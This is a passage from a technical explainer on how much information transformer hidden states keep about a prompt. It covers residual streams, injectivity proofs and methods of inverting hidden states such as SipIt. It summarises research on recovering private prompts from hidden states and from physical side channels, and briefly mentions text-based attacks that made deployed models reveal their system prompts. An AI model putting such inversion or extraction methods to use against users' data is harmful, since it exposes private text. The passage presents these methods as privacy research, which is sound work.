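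Staying below the bound guarantees that a layer can be undone, but a layer that exceeds it may still lose no information. For example, if F(x) = 2x, the layer outputs 3x, and dividing by 3 recovers the input even though the iteration diverges.

The guarantee also weakens over many layers. A layer with constant c can multiply the distance between two states by as little as 1 − c. If c is 0.5 in every layer, 32 layers could bring two states about four billion times closer together. The states would still differ in exact arithmetic, but rounding could make them equal.

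Ordinary training does not force a transformer's layers to stay below the bound, so the injectivity theorem for decoder-only models has to rely on a different argument.

### Image classifiers that discard nothing

Researchers built networks that satisfy such guarantees in 2018 and 2019, during the argument about compression. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) splits each state into two halves, a and b, and each layer outputs b and a + F(b). Because the output includes b, one can compute F(b) and subtract it to recover a, whatever F is. i-RevNet also moves pixels into extra channels where an ordinary network would shrink the image and lose them.

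The i-RevNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images, about as well as comparable ordinary networks. Yet running it backwards from the last layer before the class scores recovered the original photograph.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, kept the usual form x + F(x) and rescaled the weights during training so that every F had a Lipschitz constant below 1. They inverted the resulting i-ResNet with the iteration described above. The i-ResNet classified handwritten digits and small photographs nearly as well as networks without the constraint.

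Invertible networks show that a classifier can do well without discarding irrelevant detail. If the input is a photo of a dog in front of a sofa, for example, the top layer still retains full information about the sofa's colour. This doesn't show how much an ordinary network discards, since an ordinary network need not be invertible.

### Attention without skip connections

In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied transformers with only attention, without skip connections or MLPs. Attention takes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes the values at different positions more alike. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each layer gives each position three quarters of its own number plus one quarter of the other's. They hold 0.25 and 0.75 after one layer and 0.375 and 0.625 after two, and the difference halves with each layer.

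Real attention can collapse much faster, because its weights depend on the states. As the states become more alike, the weights become more even, and the next layer averages more thoroughly. Dong and colleagues proved that, with suitably bounded weights, the remaining difference shrinks to roughly its own cube at each layer. The layer matrix approaches rank 1, which here means that every position has the same state. That shared state might still contain information about the text as a whole, but a later attention head could no longer pick out the position where "Answer in French" had been.

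Skip connections help a deep transformer keep its positions distinct by letting each position's own state bypass the averaging, so this collapse is not inevitable. MLPs also slow the collapse.

### Measuring the layer without its skip connection

The reconstruction experiments by Spiridonov and colleagues may show how much residual networks lose in practice. They measured R², the share of the variance in a layer's input patches that a linear decoder reproduces from the layer's output. R² fell steeply with depth in seven of the nine image networks. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer that combines neighbouring pixels.

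To measure whether a layer has enough output channels for its input, they used "effective compression", the number of directions needed to capture 98% of the variation in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50, a residual network, show how closely this ratio and the score can go together, since all four have the same input and output sizes:

| Effective compression | R² |
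|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Depth predicted the score very well in VGG16 (rank correlation −0.97), where all layers are of one type, but hardly at all in ResNet50 (−0.28), where wide and narrow layers alternate.

Each score concerns only the layer's own input, which may already have lost much of the original image. A VGG16 trained to distinguish 10 kinds of object scored 0.98 in its last layer, and one trained on 100 kinds scored 0.75. Replacing the trained filters with random ones gave almost the same difference, so the difference came from the layers' inputs. A high score late in a network may therefore mean only that the layer receives simple patterns.

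The measurement also leaves out the skip path. Spiridonov and colleagues pass a patch through the layer's weights, normalization and activation function, and decode the result before any skip connection adds the input back. In a residual network, they therefore measure part of F(x), while the next block receives x + F(x). If F(x) = 0, the score is 0 even though the next block receives x unchanged, and if F(x) = −x, the score is a perfect 1 even though the next block receives only zeros.

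So the low scores for the residual networks among the nine don't show that their streams have lost the input. VGG16 and AlexNet have no skip connections, so their low scores do reflect what passes to the next layer. But the decoder receives the output from only one location, and neighbouring patches overlap, so adjacent outputs may still hold the missing detail.

### Dilution

Researchers who design transformers often say that early information becomes diluted. Suppose an embedding of length 1 enters the residual stream, and 32 layers each add one attention output and one MLP output. If all 64 updates also have length 1 and are at right angles to the embedding and to each other, the squared length of the sum is 1 + 64 = 65, and the embedding accounts for 1/65 of that, or about 1.5%.

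Yet the embedding is as readable as before. If the embedding is v for French and −v for German, the dot product of the final state with v is 1 or −1, whatever the 64 updates contain. If there is no noise, a linear probe separates the two languages perfectly.

Noise changes this, because a transformer normalizes the stream before each layer reads it. Dividing by the stream vector's length, √65 ≈ 8.1, shrinks the two readings from ±1 to about ±0.12. If a reader then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would misread the language 2% of the time at the bottom of the network and 40% at the top.

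Rounding errors in a computer are far smaller than that much noise. Interference is a more plausible problem, since some real updates overlap in direction, but random overlaps have little effect in a wide model. If the 64 updates point in random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, together they typically disturb the reading by √(64/4096), or 0.125, against a signal of 1, so the probe would still almost never be wrong. For dilution to hide the language, later layers would have to write much larger updates or write mostly along the direction the probe reads. They might, because trained updates are not random.

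Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain why the stream gets longer in the first place. For a state h and an update u,

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

Each layer's update increases the length of the residual stream vector unless it points far enough against the existing state. If the updates mostly point in the same direction as the state, which is common early in training, the length grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In one paper's experiments, the stream of a standard model became up to 120 times as long as that of the paper's alternative, which scales each layer's output to the current length of the stream.

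They are mainly concerned with the later layers. In the example above, the first update turns the state by 45 degrees, but a 65th update of the same kind would turn it by only 7 degrees. A layer can't easily compensate, because normalization removes information about the state vector's length from the layer's input. The layer could learn to write larger updates in general, but weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages that.

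This growth doesn't protect old information from deletion, since an update of length 1 can cancel the embedding as completely at the 64th step as at the first. The growth does change the balance between old and new information, and therefore what the next layer can easily read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) says that early features are still in the sum but "no longer individually addressable". Layer 30, for example, cannot retrieve the output of layer 3 separately. In the terms used earlier, this claim concerns information usable by the next layer, and the mutual information could be intact.

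### Why successive states look so similar

A long running sum also makes neighbouring states similar, which can look as if most layers do nothing. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, put a number on this. They ran 10,000 passages through sixteen language models, averaged the hidden states over each passage, and compared every layer with every other using centered kernel alignment, or CKA. CKA is 1 if one layer's states are a rotated and rescaled copy of another's, and 0 if the two are linearly unrelated. Their "effective depth" works out to

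D = 1 / (average CKA over all L² pairs of layers)

where L is the number of layers and the pairs include each layer with itself. If all layers are alike, D is 1. If they are all unrelated, D is L.

What should we expect from a model in which every layer contributes something new? Let the updates be equally large and entirely uncorrelated. State 10 is then a sum of 10 updates, and state 20 contains the same 10 and another 10, so their CKA is 10/20. In general it is i/j for layers i < j. The average over all pairs comes to (L + 1)/(2L), so

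D = 2L/(L + 1)

This is below 2 however deep the model is. With 32 layers it is 1.94, even though no layer has repeated another's work.

Fifteen of the sixteen models had an effective depth 21–44% below this reference. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, had an effective depth of 1.47, and Qwen3.5-27B, with 64, had 1.34. The exception was Gemma-3-12b at 2.30, but it also fell below the reference when Gahtan and colleagues scaled all token vectors to the same length before averaging. They traced the gap mainly to correlated updates. Models with random weights had values in the same low range. Much of the effect therefore comes from summing the updates, and little of it from what a model has learned.

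Layers can do useful work while the hidden states stay highly correlated, so an effective depth of 1.5 does not necessarily mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers. Skipping layers in experiments tests more directly whether the model uses them.

For the same reason, effective depth is weak evidence of whether information about earlier text persists. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which states vary most. A model could encode the reply language in a low-variance direction at layer 10 and delete it at layer 20 while barely changing the CKA score. Averaging over a passage also obscures which position holds which information.

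### Giving later layers direct access

If the problem is that layer 30 cannot ask for the output of layer 3, one remedy is to let it. Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in 2026, do this by dropping the running sum. The input to layer l becomes

h(l) = α₀·v₀ + α₁·v₁ + … + α₍l−1₎·v₍l−1₎

where v₀ is the embedding and each later v is one earlier layer's output. The weights α sum to one. The model computes them by comparing a learned vector, one per layer, with each stored output. A cheaper "block" version stores about eight partial sums instead of every output.

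Hyper-connections, an earlier design, keep a running state but widen it to several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams, writes its output back to each in learned proportions, and mixes the streams. A "manifold-constrained" version, mHC, makes training more stable by limiting the mixing to weighted averages. According to *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, and both models have over a trillion parameters.

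With Attention Residuals, a row of the grid no longer depends only on the row below it. Information missing from the whole of row 20 can return in row 21 if the model retrieves it from the stored output of layer 3. The data processing inequality still holds, but only for all the stored outputs taken together. It is also unclear which vector to read as the hidden state in such models. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to the mixture that the next layer would read in one design and to the sum of the four streams in the other.

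*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes all these designs as ways of storing and retrieving layer outputs, and proposes another called Linear Depth Memory. It keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a matrix M beside it. Each layer stores its output v under a short key k, and the model updates M so that M·k is as close as possible to v for all the layers so far. A later layer retrieves a mixture of the stored outputs by multiplying M by a query.

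All these designs lower the prediction error. The table shows results from three of the groups, each of which compared methods in models of the same size. Loss is the average log loss per token, and perplexity is its exponential, so lower is better for both.

| Comparison | Measure | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | Attention Residuals | The group's own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Validation loss | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |
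| González-Martínez and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Validation perplexity | 9.48 | 9.25 (mHC) | 9.26 (block) | 9.15 |
| Qin and colleagues, 18 billion | Training loss | 1.799 | 1.776 (mHC) | 1.769 (block) | 1.750 |

Qin and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model needs 1.30 times as much training compute to match mHC, 1.35 times as much to match Attention Residuals, and 1.58 times as much to match their own design.

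Wang and colleagues tested whether the designs also make better use of depth. They trained ten architectures at about 400 million parameters, making the networks narrower as they added layers. The ordinary design's loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. Over the same range, loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 with Attention Residuals and from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, and both kept improving up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, the trend held for Attention Residuals but was no longer clear for hyper-connections, which are sensitive to training settings.

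### What the gains say about lost information

The gains from the new designs could mean that the ordinary stream loses information that these designs recover, but there are other possible explanations. The early outputs might be fully present in the ordinary stream but hard for one layer to separate. Direct connections could make training easier, or extra streams could give the model more working memory. One way to test for loss would be to train a strong decoder to recover the output of layer 3 from the ordinary model's state at layer 30. Success would show that whatever the decoder recovered had not been lost, but failure would be ambiguous, for the reasons that apply to any probe.

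Some evidence counts against explaining these results simply as recovered information. More complete access to earlier outputs doesn't always help. At 400 million parameters, González-Martínez and colleagues got a perplexity of 12.35 when layers could reach every earlier output, worse than the 12.12 they got when layers could reach only the block sums. Their own memory did best, at 12.08, although it stores a compressed record. Its keys have eight numbers, so each part of the memory matrix can reproduce at most eight unrelated outputs exactly, fewer than the network has layers.

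The parallel streams do not need to stay distinct either. mHC beat the ordinary design even though, as Wang and colleagues found, its mixing makes the four streams carry nearly the same old information by the top of the network. The effective number of independent routes through the mixing was about 1.5, compared with about 2.7 for unconstrained hyper-connections. This convergence resembles the collapse Dong and colleagues described, except that the averaging is across streams instead of positions.

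Some of the gains have little to do with depth. Qin and colleagues' design lets each layer use several versions of every stored output, most of them blended with the outputs at the preceding few tokens. In a smaller model, the loss was 1.867 with Attention Residuals, 1.847 with the full design, and 1.862 with the design minus the blending, so about three quarters of the improvement depended on information from neighbouring tokens. Results can also depend on the training text. On a second collection of texts, Luo and colleagues found that plain Attention Residuals did worse than the ordinary design at 1 billion parameters, though those runs also started from different initial settings.

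The ordinary stream is hard to replace. When González-Martínez and colleagues fed each layer only what it retrieved from the matrix, perplexity rose by 1.88. When they kept the retrieval but stopped adding each layer's output to the old state, it rose by 0.87. Removing the memory altogether and returning to the ordinary design raised perplexity by only 0.78. A compressed memory helps when it is added to the running sum, but using it to replace the sum is worse than having no memory at all.

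### A stream that keeps an early state

The most direct evidence that a network can benefit from keeping an early state comes from a diffusion language model, which fills in many hidden tokens at once instead of generating text from left to right. In *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026) gave a 337-million-parameter model two residual streams, with learned reading, writing and mixing. Its perplexity on the hidden tokens was 5.71% lower than with an ordinary residual connection. A single stream with learned update strengths lowered perplexity by 2.50%, less than half as much.

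The two streams developed different roles without being assigned them. After the first of the 16 blocks, one stream stayed close to its early state. Over the next eight blocks, attention and MLPs drew about 6% of their input from this stream and wrote about 3% of their output to it, while the other stream accumulated information from the visible tokens at the hidden positions. Late layers then began to read from the preserved stream again.

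Alimaskina and colleagues checked this by replacing states and measuring the loss on the hidden tokens. For scale, the model with an ordinary residual connection had a loss 0.066 higher than the two-stream model. Halfway up the network, they replaced the preserved stream at the visible positions with its state after the first block, and the loss rose by only 0.006. Swapping preserved states between positions raised the loss much more, so the stream held information specific to each token. Later in the network, they overwrote both streams at the visible positions with copies of one. Keeping only the preserved stream raised the loss by 0.010, compared with 0.148 for keeping only the other.

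These interventions show that the late layers use information that the early layers set aside, which a lower loss alone would not show. They can't show that a single-stream model loses this information, because such a model might keep it in other directions of its one stream. The pattern was weaker in models that generate text from left to right, as most chat models do. With two streams, those models read from both throughout their layers, and with three or four, the preserved stream drifted from its early state sooner.

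## Proofs and experiments on recovering a prompt from hidden states

Normalization, averaging by attention and updates that cancel each other could all turn two different inputs into the same state. Even so, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only model working in exact arithmetic practically never gives two different prompts the same last-token state. If r(s) is the final layer's last-token state for a prompt s, then for all prompts that fit in the context window

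s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability 1. The probability refers to the random weights at the start of training.

This property is weaker than the i-ResNet's, whose layers map any two different input vectors to different outputs. A language model accepts only a finite number of prompts, so its layers only have to do this for a finite set of vectors.

### Why exact collisions are so unlikely

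Nikolaou and colleagues call it a collision when two prompts have equal states, and their proof is about which weights would cause one. In a model with a single weight w, for example, one prompt might have the state w² and the other w + 2. These are equal only if w is 2 or −1, and a w drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either number.

The proof extends this to billions of weights by using the fact that a transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the sums, products and compositions built from them, which covers attention, normalization and the usual MLPs. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. This can fail with ReLU,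 which is not real-analytic. If the two states were relu(w) and relu(2w), both would be 0 for every negative w, so half of all draws from the bell curve would produce a collision.

The squared distance between the two prompts' states is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing an example of weights that separate the prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, they switch off all the attention and MLPs, so that the last state is just an embedding plus a position vector, and choose these vectors so that the two prompts' states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, as with "Answer in French:" and "Answer in German:", they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs and copy a number that depends on it. The later layers pass the result on unchanged.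 Because the vocabulary and context window are finite, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is still zero.

Training could in principle undo this. Gradient descent replaces the weights θ with

θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η the step size. If the loss were θ²/2 and η were 1, a single step would send every starting weight to 0, and nothing would prevent 0 from being a collision. The proof therefore looks at the determinant of the update's Jacobian, the factor by which a step stretches or shrinks a small volume of weight space. This is real-analytic too, so it is again enough to find one point where it isn't zero. When all the weights are zero, the eigenvalues that Nikolaou and colleagues derive give a determinant of

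(1 − η²‖b − p‖²)ᵈ

Here d is the width of the hidden state, b gives every token the same probability, and p is the correct answer in the training data. The length ‖b − p‖ is below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. A training step therefore almost never maps a region with volume to a set without volume. After any finite number of steps, the weights still have a continuous distribution and the collisions have probability 0.

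von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to the last-token state at every layer separately, and to Adam, the type of optimizer that most developers use.

### Conditions and exceptions

Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. The hidden state must have at least four dimensions, and each layer must have at least one attention head. The MLPs must use a real-analytic activation function. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use one.

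The conditions on training are harder to meet, because they describe an idealized run with exact real numbers. Von Strauss points out that the argument doesn't cover runs that clip large gradients or update the weights in low precision, and both are common. A computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, so strictly speaking no real model has a continuous distribution of weights. The proof therefore doesn't rule out collisions in real models, though these gaps don't show that collisions occur.

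Collisions are also easy to build on purpose. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves the hidden states unchanged at every layer. Giving two positions the same position vector can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress any remaining position signal. Nikolaou and colleagues regard such cases as artificial, but *TIDE* (2026) describes something close to the identical-embedding case in ordinary models. Rare tokens get so little training that their embeddings end up short and noisy. For the example pairs in the paper, the two tokens' average hidden states stayed close through nearly all layers and separated only in the last few. These tokens are not exact duplicates, so they don't contradict the theorem, but a decoder has to read the state very precisely to tell them apart.

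The theorem gives no minimum distance. In the one-weight model, w = 2.0000001 avoids a collision as surely as w = 5 does.

### Searching for collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token states of 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. They compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, counting any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. The table gives the smallest distance.

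| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Another comparison in the same paper gives 1.274 instead of 0.620 for Llama's final layer. The closest prompts the researchers inspected were near-copies, such as two pieces of code that differed only in a few blank lines at the end.

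The vectors in the residual stream get longer in later layers, which increases every distance between them, so larger distances don't necessarily mean that these layers push prompts apart. In similar tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss also saw the smallest distances grow, but they were roughly stable from layer to layer once corrected for the length of the states.

Most pairs of random prompts have little in common, so they are not a hard test. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. In Gemma3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. That is ten times the number of pairs of single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the two prompts in each pair apparently differed only in the last token. The test therefore covers differences in the token at the position being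 read, but not differences in the text before it.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to whether earlier text persists. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predict "dog" every time, and the last tokens are identical, so any difference between the last-token states must come from the passage. The smallest distance between any two of these states in the final layer was 3.5 in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. The final state therefore contains traces of earlier text that the next word doesn't depend on. These distances don't show whether anyone could recover the passage from those traces.

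### Limited precision and long prompts

A year before the theorem, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that, for certain sequences of inputs, the final last-token states of two different prompts come arbitrarily close together. This is consistent with the theorem, because very close states are still different until a computer rounds them to the same value.

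Suppose one coordinate of the state is the average of 1,000 numbers, one per token, each either 0 or 1. Changing one token moves the average from 0.700 to 0.701. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available values in this range are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 179/256 and the change is lost from that coordinate. Barbero and colleagues attribute some of models' mistakes in counting and copying to this kind of loss.

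Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, put a limit on how much one earlier token can matter. In a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens, changing one token before the last changes the output at the last position by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the model. The main reason is that attention weights sum to one and a fixed model's attention scores have an upper limit. As the prompt grows, the largest weight that any one position can get shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

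The bound falls towards zero for a sufficiently long prompt. But with 32 layers, the logarithm is raised to the 31st power, and the bound keeps rising until the prompt length n reaches e³¹, or about 29 trillion tokens. The result is important for understanding what a fixed model can do with unlimited input, but it doesn't rule out a strong influence of early tokens at the prompt lengths people use today.

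When von Strauss rounded the last-token states of about 100,000 texts to 8 bits per number, all of them remained distinct. At 4 bits, some collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Longer texts were also less well separated. Among the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, each differing token changed the state less when the texts were longer. Nikolaou and colleagues report no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights rather than the hidden states, which the models still computed at higher precision.

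There is a simple condition under which rounding is harmless. If the smallest distance between two states is m and each state has d coordinates, rounding every coordinate to a multiple of δ can't cause a collision as long as

δ < m/√d

Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the smallest distance in the middle layer was 0.129, so any δ below about 0.002 is safe for those 100,000 prompts. Coarser rounding might also be safe, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

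For long enough prompts, collisions are unavoidable at any fixed precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues note in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits, and it is easy to count them. (The calculation that follows does not come from any of these papers.) A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

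Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a state has enough bit patterns to give every sequence of up to about 3,900 tokens its own pattern. Beyond that length, there are more sequences than patterns, so some sequences must share one. A prompt of 128,000 arbitrary tokens would need about 2.2 million bits, or 33 times what the state can hold. The theorem is about real numbers, and its conclusion is false at this precision for a context window of that size.

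Ordinary text needs far fewer bits, because much of it is predictable. The models compared in the previous section had losses equivalent to roughly 2.5 to 4 bits per token. At 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 22,000 tokens. This is still an upper limit, because it assumes the model uses every bit of the state to store the prompt and none to predict the next token.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the prompt, the information is still present. That is reasonable for a prompt of a few hundred words, but a single state can't contain every detail of a long enough document. This limit doesn't apply to the layer matrix, because it gains another 65,536 bits with each token.

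### SipIt: recovering a prompt from the states of all positions

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It needs the model's weights and the state at every position.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the prompt is "a b", and an observer has the two hidden states from layer 12. In a decoder-only model, the first state depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each resulting state with the first observed one. Only "a" matches. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares their second states with the second observed one. Only "a b" matches, so the second token is "b".

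This takes at most six checks, three per position, while there are nine possible prompts. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, SipIt needs at most about a million checks, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

It rarely needs that many in practice, because it uses the observed state to choose which token to try next. It starts with a vector that stands in for the unknown embedding, adjusts it to bring the model's state closer to the observed one, and tries the token with the nearest embedding that it hasn't yet ruled out. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it found each token after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

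| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Prompts recovered exactly | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 s |
| GPT-2, on Wikipedia text | 50 | 100 | 100% | 129 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 s |

On the 20-token prompts, trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 65 minutes on average. An earlier gradient-based method, adapted from work on image models, recovered nothing. In tests with prompts of up to 200 tokens, recovering the prompt from the last layer took only slightly longer than recovering it from the first.

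*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), a later paper by a separate team, reports that SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary hidden states in every model tested. When the researchers steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states to change its behaviour, SipIt failed at the first token. SipIt accepts a token only if the states match almost exactly, and no prompt produces exactly the steered states. But steering didn't hide much of the prompt. The steered states stayed close to the ordinary ones, and projecting them back onto ordinary states recovered the original prompt exactly in some cases and with small deviations in others.

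SipIt matters for privacy. Some systems run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send the resulting states to a server, and others store states for later use. Anyone who has those states and the model's weights can use SipIt to recover the text, so Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data protection rules should treat the states like the text itself.

### What SipIt does not test

SipIt's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems that earlier text persists, because the algorithm never has to recover earlier tokens from a single state. At each position, it already has all the preceding tokens and only has to identify the current one.

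If a model's attention were switched off, no information would move between positions, so the last token's state would contain nothing about the rest of the prompt. SipIt would still recover the whole prompt, because each token can be read from the state at its own position. It would even work on row 0 of the grid, where each state is just an embedding and a position vector.

SipIt therefore needs much less than the theorem provides. It only requires that two different tokens following the same text produce different states at their own position. Its success at the last layer shows that each token remains identifiable at that position through all the intervening layers. This is persistence through depth, but at the token's own position. For example, "French" can still be identified from the state at the position where "French" appeared.

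One could in principle recover the prompt from the last-token state alone by running every possible prompt and looking for a match. For a 20-token prompt with Llama's vocabulary, that would take about 10¹⁰² runs. Nikolaou and colleagues say that designing an efficient algorithm for this case is not trivial and leave it to future work.

### When the search fails

Recovery can depend heavily on the method, even when the hidden states certainly contain the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows this in an experiment on GPT-2 Small. Its method also works through the prompt one position at a time, using the last layer's states. SipIt tests real tokens throughout its search, whereas this method first adjusts a vector that needn't match any token, for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps, then tests the nearest tokens and commits to one.

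With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski mainly credit the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps probably helped too, since an earlier test reached about 84% with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%, while SipIt recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster. Since SipIt could recover every prompt, the failures were due to the search rather than missing information.

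The most frequent mistakes involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma, while names, technical terms and digits were recovered much more accurately. Common function words have embeddings that lie close together, so a small error in the vector is enough to select the wrong one. This pattern is bad for privacy, because passwords and surnames are easier to recover than function words.

After choosing each token, Słowikowski and Majewski measured how far the model's state was from the observed one. The difference was almost zero as long as every token was right. After one wrong token, the states at later positions no longer matched, and the total error rose by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt. Later states therefore depend measurably on earlier tokens, at least over ten tokens, though this doesn't mean the earlier tokens are easy to identify from them.

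### Reading earlier text from one state or from the output

A trained decoder can recover an approximate version of the prompt from a single hidden state. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), the researchers first predict a model's hidden state from physical measurements of the device it runs on. A small network then expands this vector of 2,048 numbers into a sequence of 48 vectors, and T5, an older language model, turns the sequence into text. The researchers trained this decoder on prompts they had run through the public model themselves, aiming to recover the meaning of the prompt rather than its exact wording.

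Work on recovering prompts from a model's output is also relevant, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's hidden state alone. Any information those probabilities contain about the prompt must therefore also be in that state.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from a single vector of next-token probabilities. The reconstructions were typically approximate, but they showed that the scores for all the words the model didn't choose contain a good deal of information about the prompt. In 2025, Murtaza Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities from a series of generated tokens and recovered more prompts exactly. They could compress each set of probabilities considerably, because a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 computes all its scores from a few thousand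 numbers in the final state. Their method uses several last-token states, one for each generated token, so its success doesn't show that any one of them contains the whole prompt.

Trained decoders can mislead because they also learn what prompts usually look like. If a hidden state encodes only that someone wants a short poem about autumn, a decoder may produce a plausible request that happens to be nearly right. Exact recovery of something unpredictable, such as a random string of digits, would be much better evidence that the state contains the details of the prompt.

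Other methods use only the text that a model writes. *PTP* (2026) reports that a 2024 method needs several responses to the same hidden prompt and mostly recovers the prompt's meaning, not its exact words. It also cites an evaluation in which simple text-based attacks made deployed models reveal their system prompts. Such an attack can succeed even if no single state near the end of the text contains the instructions, because the model can look them up again for every word it writes.

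## Layer-by-layer measurements of what language models keep from their input

Most decoders are much cruder than SipIt, and what a linear probe can extract from a hidden state varies considerably from layer to layer. Researchers have been measuring this variation in transformers since at least 2019.

### How the training objective affects a token

The experiment by Voita and colleagues, in which a token's identity faded and then returned, mainly compared training objectives. They trained the same six-layer network separately to predict the next token, to fill in blanks and to translate. In the next-token model, the estimated information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less, probably because a second network generates the translation from the top layer's states, which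 therefore have to preserve the exact words.

The information came back only in the masked model. During training, this model had to predict 15% of the tokens. Most of these were masked out, but some were swapped for a random token and some were left unchanged, so the model could not rely on the token it received. It had to work out the correct token from the words on both sides, and those words could restore what the position had lost in lower layers.

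A left-to-right model has no such source. Attention runs only backwards, so the states at earlier positions are the same whatever token comes at position t. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, token t can affect h(l+1, t) only through h(l, t), and the data processing inequality applies to a single column after all:

I(token t; h(l+1, t) | earlier tokens) ≤ I(token t; h(l, t) | earlier tokens)

The bar means "given". Suppose a probe identifies "French" poorly at the word's own position in layer 15 of a decoder-only model, but does so well in layer 25. The word can't have been recovered from another position. Either layer 25 holds it in a form that the probe can read more easily, or the preceding words have made it easier to guess.

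Because mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, Voita and colleagues also checked the result with nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words that have similar embeddings, such as "are" and "was" for "is". They counted how many of a state's closest neighbours belonged to the same word, and the curves were much the same as those for mutual information.

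In the next-token model, neighbouring states became less likely to share the same preceding word as depth increased. Information about how a word fits grammatically with the text on its left first increased and then declined, while information about what might follow grew. This looks like the compression that the information bottleneck theory predicts. But nearest neighbours reflect only what dominates a state, so a faint trace of the preceding word could remain without changing them.

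### Names and words made of several tokens

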